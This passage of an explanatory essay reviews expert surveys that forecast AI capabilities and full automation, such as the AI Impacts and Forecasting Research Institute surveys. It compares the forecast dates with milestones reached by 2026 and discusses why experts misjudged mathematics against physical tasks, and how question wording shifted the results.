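For 2022, the table shows how far the typical answer moved by 2023 among people given the first format. The number after each 2023 date is the task's rank among all 39 tasks, where 1 is the soonest.

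| Task | 2016 forecast | Change from 2022 to 2023 | 2023 forecast and place | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answering** | | | | |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 1.6 years sooner | By 2028 (4) | Done |
| **Optimisation and games** | | | | |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 1.0 year sooner | By 2028 (5) | Done in 2019 |
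| Beat the best go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | 1.6 years sooner | 2030–2033 (32) | Not shown |
| **Symbolic work** | | | | |
| Write simple Python programs such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 2.5 years sooner | About 2025 (1) | Done by 2021 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | Not asked | Not asked in 2022 | 2030–2033 (33) | Done by 2025 |
| **Abstract thinking** | | | | |
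| Match a novice at an unfamiliar computer game within ten minutes | 2028 | 2.4 years sooner | By about 2030 (25) | Done for simple games |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2.9 years sooner | 2030–2033 (30) | Done in 2025 |
| Choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 0.1 years later | 2045 (38) | Mostly done in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked in 2022 | 2050 (39) | Done in 2026 |
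| **Open-ended work** | | | | |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 1.2 years sooner | By 2028 (2) | Done by 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | 6.1 years sooner | About 2030 (26) | Unclear |
| Do a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference | Not asked | Not asked in 2022 | 2042 (37) | Not reliably |
| **Physical work** | | | | |
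| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 0.7 years sooner | By about 2030 (24) | Not done |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | 0.4 years later | 2030–2033 (29) | Not shown |
| Install the wiring in a new house | Not asked | Not asked in 2022 | 2040 (36) | Not done |

The other two tasks forecast to take more than ten years were replicating a machine learning paper and working out the equations that govern a virtual world, both at 12 years.

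Whether some of the forecasts came true is a matter of judgement. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019, but it didn't play in the World Series of Poker. GitHub's Copilot was writing short Python functions in 2021. In 2025, finalists in a DARPA contest built systems that found and patched real flaws in open-source software without human help. Later that year, the Chinese model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a Putnam paper, where the best human score was 90.

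The question about long-standing problems requires the machine to work "without more input from humans". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count, because Levent Alpöge guided the work. OpenAI's October results fit better, since most came from a single prompt. The theorem task requires the machine to choose theorems as well as prove them, and machines have shown much less ability to choose them. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes the same difficulty with its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By mid-year the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

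The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence that machines can't do a task when few people have tried to automate it. Several well-funded companies are trying hard to build robots that fold clothes, so their failure to match a shop employee's speed suggests that they can't do it yet. But hardly anyone has a commercial reason to build a robot that assembles every LEGO set, or to train a go program on only 50,000 games. A leading laboratory might manage either within a year if it tried.

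### Dates for things that had already happened

In 2023, four years after Pluribus, respondents still predicted a future date for poker. The organisers had kept every task from 2016, including any they thought machines had already done. Respondents who don't follow poker research have to guess, and the question implies even to well-informed ones that the task is still to come. The gamma curve also forces a future date, because it starts from a zero chance on the day of the survey.

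Respondents in 2022 also expected AI to start writing simple Python programs around 2027, although Copilot had been available for a year. The 2023 dates for the easiest tasks therefore show that many specialists don't know the state of the art outside their own field, and are poor evidence of what researchers expected from future systems.

Respondents in surveys after 2016 also gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the rounds. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. The average shift was one year. In the comparison by format, only 7 of the 32 changes were statistically significant.

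An early check suggests that the 2016 respondents were fairly accurate about how many tasks AI would achieve. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved by February 2023. The average forecast gave about six tasks at least a 50% chance of happening by then, but the less likely tasks also add to the expected total. For example, six tasks with a chance of about one half would produce three successes on average, and twenty others with a 35% chance each would produce seven more. The paper warns that its judgements were somewhat subjective, and that accuracy on near-term tasks may not be a good guide to accuracy on distant ones.

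That warning was justified. The largest errors turned out to be in the distant forecasts.

### Mathematics came early and laundry late

The next table compares how long respondents expected to wait with how long the wait has been. It counts the theorem task as done.

| Task and survey | Expected wait | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing open problem (2023) | 27 years | 3 years | 9 times too long |
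| Publishable theorems (2023) | 22 years | Under 3 years | More than 7 times too long |
| Publishable theorems (2016) | 43 years | About 10 years | 4 times too long |
| Putnam competition (2016) | 34 years | 9.5 years | 3.6 times too long |
| Folding laundry (2016) | 5.6 years | Over 10.5 years so far | At least 1.9 times too short |
| Any LEGO set (2016) | 8.4 years | Over 10.5 years so far | At least 1.25 times too short |

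Respondents' forecasts were much closer for language and programming than for mathematics. They expected AI to write good school essays in 2026, and ChatGPT did so about three years earlier. Simple Python programs also came about three years early. Bad luck or vague wording could explain these errors, but not the larger ones in mathematics.

The house-wiring forecast isn't due until 2040, so it may still prove right. No robot had tried to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case when Epoch AI graded such tasks in February 2026, and wiring a house is harder. Another 14 years doesn't look unreasonable.

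Respondents got dates wrong, but they ranked tasks of the same kind in the right order. In mathematics they expected machines to master the Putnam competition first, then publishable theorems, then a long-standing problem, and machines reached them in that order. Among physical tasks they put laundry before LEGO and LEGO before wiring, and robots are closest to doing laundry. Machines can also do most of the dozen tasks that respondents ranked soonest, such as translation, transcription and reading aloud.

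Respondents went wrong in ranking different kinds of task against each other. Machines have now done four of the tasks, at least for the most part: the Putnam competition, patching a security flaw, publishable theorems and a long-standing problem. They haven't been shown to do four others reliably: laundry, LEGO, wiring and a machine learning paper. Pairing each task in the first group with each in the second gives 16 pairs. In 2023 respondents put the right task first in only 4 of them, while tossing a coin would have got about 8 right. They were badly wrong about how mathematics compares with work done by hand. Their whole ranking wasn't necessarily worse than chance, because these eight tasks are among the hardest to rank.

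### Why specialists got this wrong

One explanation is that respondents judged each task by how hard it is for people. A new shop assistant can learn to fold shirts in a day, an electrician trains for years, and few people publish in a top mathematics journal. The 2023 ranking follows roughly the same order, with laundry 24th, wiring 36th and theorems 38th. Moravec warned against this kind of reasoning in 1988.

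Another explanation is that respondents extrapolated from what AI was good and bad at in 2023. Grace and colleagues point out that Stanford's AI Index for 2024 still reported that AI trailed people at competition mathematics. Three months after it appeared, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The change in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 also fits this explanation. After a year of seeing chatbots write fluent prose, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about six years earlier than before, but their forecasts for proving theorems hardly changed. The theorem result is imprecise, however, because the data are compatible with a shift of seven years in either direction.

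In both 2016 and 2023, robots were poor at folding laundry, yet respondents expected them to succeed within about seven years. Extrapolation can't explain these forecasts. The respondents had published at general machine learning conferences, and many may never have worked with a robot.

The wording of the questions accounts for part of the error. The laundry task requires a robot to fold as well and as fast as a person, so a robot that folds 99% of garments correctly but takes several times as long fails, though a laundry might still use it.

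By contrast, the task about long-standing problems is easier than it sounds, because the machine can choose any problem from a list. If a list has 50 problems and a machine has an independent 5% chance of solving each, its chance of solving at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The chances aren't independent, since a model that lacks some ability may fail on all 50, but a long list still helps. Respondents who imagined a machine working on one famous problem would have given too late a date. The choice of problems can't explain the error on the Putnam competition, where the machine has to solve the problems it is given.

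### Newer forecasts made the same mistake

Experts surveyed more recently knew much more about language models but still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same group, gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute published the seven prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, in 2000. AI solved one in November 2026, if a proof made jointly with a mathematician counts.

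This one success doesn't prove the panel wrong, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But the panel's forecast for programming was also too low. It expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard coding problems in 2030, and models reached that level within months of the survey closing, several years early.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI completes at a given success rate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

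| Group | Best 80% horizon expected by the end of 2026 | Year with even odds of an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts put it in 2030. Either they expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they didn't work out what their shorter forecast implied. The public's two answers are even harder to reconcile, since the public expected almost as much progress as the experts by December but ten more years before an eight-hour horizon.

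METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May. The survey lasted only a few weeks and was near its end by then, so many of the forecasters had probably answered without seeing the result.

### Would any of the three accounts have done better?

The same 16 pairs can be used to compare the respondents' forecasts with the three accounts of what determines the order of automation. Each pair matches a mathematics or security task with another task, which is physical in twelve pairs and writing a machine learning paper in the other four.

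| Source of the ranking | Mathematics and security before physical work (12 pairs) | Mathematics and security before a machine learning paper (4 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents in 2023 | 2 right | 2 right |
| Routine work goes first | Mostly wrong | No clear prediction |
| Skills shaped by evolution go last | 12 right | No clear prediction |
| Tasks with cheap checks go first | 12 right, if the cost of each attempt counts | 4 right |

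Someone forecasting from the routine-work view would have made the same mistake as the respondents. Frey and Osborne's classifier rated mathematicians as safer from automation than electricians, and electricians as safer than most manual workers. In their text, Frey and Osborne were more cautious about robots, but they still gave no reason to expect machines to prove new theorems before they could fold shirts.

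The evolutionary account is right about the physical tasks, since grasping is a much older skill than algebra. It doesn't explain why AI proved theorems before it wrote machine learning papers, since both depend on recent skills, and Erdil expected AI research to be among the first kinds of work automated.

How easily results can be checked explains that difference well. A proof assistant can grade a proof in minutes, and a crash can show that a security flaw is real, but judging whether a study was worth doing takes an expert's time. Explaining physical work also requires Wei's condition that many checks can run at once. Anyone can compare a finished LEGO model with the picture on the box, so ease of judging alone would wrongly predict early automation. But every attempt needs a robot, a set of bricks and someone to take the model apart again.

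Either of these two accounts would therefore have given better forecasts than the respondents did, and together they cover all 16 pairs. The comparison is unfair to the respondents in one way, though, because Erdil and Wei could see what language models were good at and the respondents, in 2016, could not. Erdil published his version in December 2024, and Wei published his in 2025.

In his 1998 landscape of human abilities, Moravec predicted that machines would master theorem proving well before hand-eye coordination. Eighteen years later, the survey's average forecasts placed robots that can fold laundry nearly 38 years before computers that can produce publishable theorems. Each average was based on answers from about 30 machine learning researchers.

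## Forecasts of automating everything, and how far to trust them

AI Impacts also asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. It worded the question in two ways, and in 2023 the two forecasts differed by 69 years.

### One event with two dates

Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is called full automation of labor (FAOL). Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage people have simply because they are human, such as being acceptable on a jury.

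| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. A consistent respondent must therefore think FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given date, and averaging consistent answers can't reverse that order. Yet the published averages put FAOL much later than HLMI. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL in 2023, and the gap appeared in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know its cause, but they point out some differences between the questions.

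People in the FAOL group first estimated when four particular occupations would be automated, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to go and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who reads the words "every task" and pictures typical office work. The forecasts for single tasks support this explanation. Respondents expected machines to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics by 2050, three years after the date they gave for machines being able to do every task, which would include solving that problem.

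Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so people who fear a war or a ban on AI might have given later dates for FAOL. This can't explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. On average, respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2051 at over 50%, but the chance of FAOL at only 20%. Disruption alone would produce that difference only if they saw at least a 60% chance that it would stop automation by then.

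Respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions, because the word "occupation" brings to mind licences, employers and customers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, writing that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of that report, though, so it is weak evidence of how people read the question.

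If respondents gave later dates for FAOL because they had thought harder about difficult jobs, 2116 deserves more weight than 2047. If they were thinking about adoption, 2047 is the better forecast of feasibility. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending those rates gives a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL one. But that median describes a typical field, and the slowest field may take much longer.

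### Asking for years or for probabilities

The forecast also depends on how the question is asked. People gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years (by 2040) when asked to name the year for a given probability, but within 34 years (by 2057) when asked to name the probability for a given year. The 2047 date combines both sets of answers.

Those 17 years are more than the 13 by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. Both surveys used the same mix of formats, so the mix does not explain the move. In 2023, even the format that produced longer forecasts gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

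The table shows the median answers before any curve fitting, from Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until an even chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

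Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines them, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method doesn't reach 80% for FAOL until 2843, because people who think it will take many centuries hold the average down. Adamczewski instead uses the median, which doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are.

That choice changes the dates a lot, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. His 2073 is therefore another reasonable summary of the same answers, not a correction of 2047. Neither date shows how widely respondents disagreed. The middle half put the chance of full automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%. Few gave answers close to the average of around 50% for FAOL by 2100, because many were nearly sure it would have happened by then and many were nearly sure it wouldn't.

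### Which jobs respondents put last

The four occupations in the FAOL questions were truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. In 2016 the average forecast was a 50% chance of automating truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. All three dates were later in 2023, though those for truck drivers and salespeople were still no later than about the mid-2030s. The 2023 date for surgeons was also later than the one for HLMI, even though HLMI would cover every task in surgery.

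Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The date for automating AI researchers' work moved even more, while the date for truck drivers barely changed. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and respondents could see AI getting better at writing code.

Still, the occupations they named as among the last to be automated were most often in the "computer and mathematical" group, which includes their own kind of work. People know the difficult parts of their own job better than those of other jobs. These respondents had all published AI research, and few of them would have known how much skill it takes to rewire an old house. After AI's successes in mathematics and programming in 2026, their choice looks poor, although some of these jobs may last because they involve choosing which problems to study.

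Respondents disagreed widely even about a job as familiar as retail sales. Their median estimate of the chance that machines could fully do the job by 2043 was 50%, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 30% to 90%. Some may have pictured a website that recommends shoes, and others a person who fetches the shoes and checks the fit.

### What a panel of experts expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a newer forecast, for a narrower range of work. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members whether and when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

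- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

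The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which experts give a 0.8 chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from two different questions.

AGI as the panel defines it should be easier to achieve than HLMI, since it excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and can cost up to five times as much as people. Yet the panel's date is later than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The choice of respondents and the wording of the question evidently affect the date at least as much as the difficulty of the goal does. The AI Futures Project also forecasts the automation of office work, and gives it a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028.

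In the time-horizon forecast described earlier, the panel expected 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR's result for the Mythos preview on 8 May was already 3.1 hours. Most of the progress that the experts had expected over eight months therefore appeared within three weeks of the survey's opening.

The panel's members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in this survey, using a ten-level scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

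### Forecasts for robots

The panel's AGI date does not cover dexterity, and the institute surveyed the panel about robotics separately. The panel has also forecast the use of driverless taxis, which do physical work without hands. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster and 12% for the public.

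Yarrow Bouchard collected several forecasts about household robots on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments on a post by the pseudonymous writer titotal about the panel's survey. Experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 thought that within ten years machines could take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores around 2035.

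Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* covers a more precise task, and its 19 forecasters expect robots to do it in August 2030. That is ten years before AI researchers expected a robot to wire a house, although both tasks involve pushing connectors into awkward places. A computer has standard parts and fits on a table, which could justify part of the difference. Still, 19 forecasters are too few to put much weight on the date.

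### Newer surveys of researchers and economists

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers again in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The 2023 forecast for the same kind of task was 2050, so another year of AI progress had not made researchers more optimistic about it. Less than two years after the survey, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

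Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The groups largely agreed about AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 45% chance of slow progress, and the other groups gave between 38% and 41%.

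Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about economic growth and employment mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Suppose two economists both see a 20% chance of rapid AI progress and expect the economy to grow by 2% a year without it. If one expects 3% growth with rapid progress and the other expects 10%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.6%. So an economist who forecasts modest growth may still expect machines to be able to do most work soon.

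### Who answers

HLMI forecasts vary greatly with who makes them. According to Epoch AI, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey of published researchers. Most had little professional experience of AI, and people who follow such a newsletter probably already expect rapid progress.

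Surveys of established experts have their own selection problems, because few people reply. Karger and colleagues invited up to 2,200 people from the AI industry, and only 27 are in the results. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but it can't compare the opinions of those who answered with those of people who didn't. Forecasts also differ by background. In all three of the AI Impacts surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

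Experts' professional field seems to matter less. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute made 408 comparisons between these groups' forecasts and found statistically significant differences in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in forecasts to each expert's uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. Asking more experts would make the average forecast more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty or the disagreement.

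Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. But according to Todd, superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 even more than AI experts did.

### How well people forecast a year ahead

The AI Digest survey tested forecasts for the end of 2025. Its respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

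| Quantity | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

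The median forecast was close on most benchmarks but only about half the true figure for revenue. Part of that error came from a starting figure that was some months old. With a newer one, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $19 billion, still far too low.

This record doesn't help much in judging whose long-range forecast is right, because people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about HLMI if one of them thinks high scores are weak evidence of ability at real work.

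A good forecast for one year doesn't guarantee a good one for the next. Todd was among the panel's more optimistic members on FrontierMath, and in August 2025 he expected a best score of 32% at the end of 2026. The best model had reached 94% by September. By contrast, Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

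Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that successful AI forecasters earned their reputation by extending technical trends, and that their record on politics, the economy and culture is worse. If so, good benchmark forecasts are a stronger reason to trust someone's views on what will be feasible than to trust their views on adoption.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting HLMI or FAOL, because neither has happened. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. They also note that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

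### A percentage that meant something else

A reporting error changed the meaning of one of the panel's results. The institute described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The report originally gave the average expert's chance of this scenario as 23%. But the institute had asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events.

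The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress an 11% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.11 × 90% + 0.89 × 15%, or about 23%. As titotal points out, this share is also the answer that would score best under the panel's rules. The question ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people probably gave a probability and others a share, so nobody can tell what the average expert believed.

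The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected the report and its summary post, *Introducing LEAP*, which both now give 23% as the share of the panel. The institute defends the original question because forecasts can be checked against the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a sensible reason to ask it, but titotal suggests also asking people directly how likely they think each scenario is. The problem affects one of the report's 18 questions.

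Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objects that the slowest scenario was too optimistic to serve as a baseline. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. Panel members who expected less progress had no slower option to choose. These robots seem less far-fetched now, since by February 2026 a robot could load a dishwasher at about 60% of human speed. The objection to the format still holds, because the options offered can influence how much progress people consider normal.

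### What the surveys are good for

In their forecasts for single tasks, respondents ranked similar tasks well but misjudged whether mathematics or manual work would be automated first. The same mistake probably explains which occupations they expected to be automated last.

Surveys are better at showing how much informed people disagree. In the raw answers, many researchers saw a substantial chance of HLMI much sooner than 2047, and many others thought it very unlikely even by 2060. An employer who reads only "2047" would miss this range and may conclude that little will change for twenty years. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around one date. A college that trains electricians could ask what it would do if robots learned the trade by 2035, or if they still couldn't do it in 2060.

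Changes between surveys can be informative when the organisers keep the wording and the mix of respondents the same, because any bias from the wording then affects each survey similarly. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier. But between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by only one year, and the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

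Even a steady trend towards earlier dates would be hard to use, because someone who expects to move their forecast earlier next year already has a reason to move it today.
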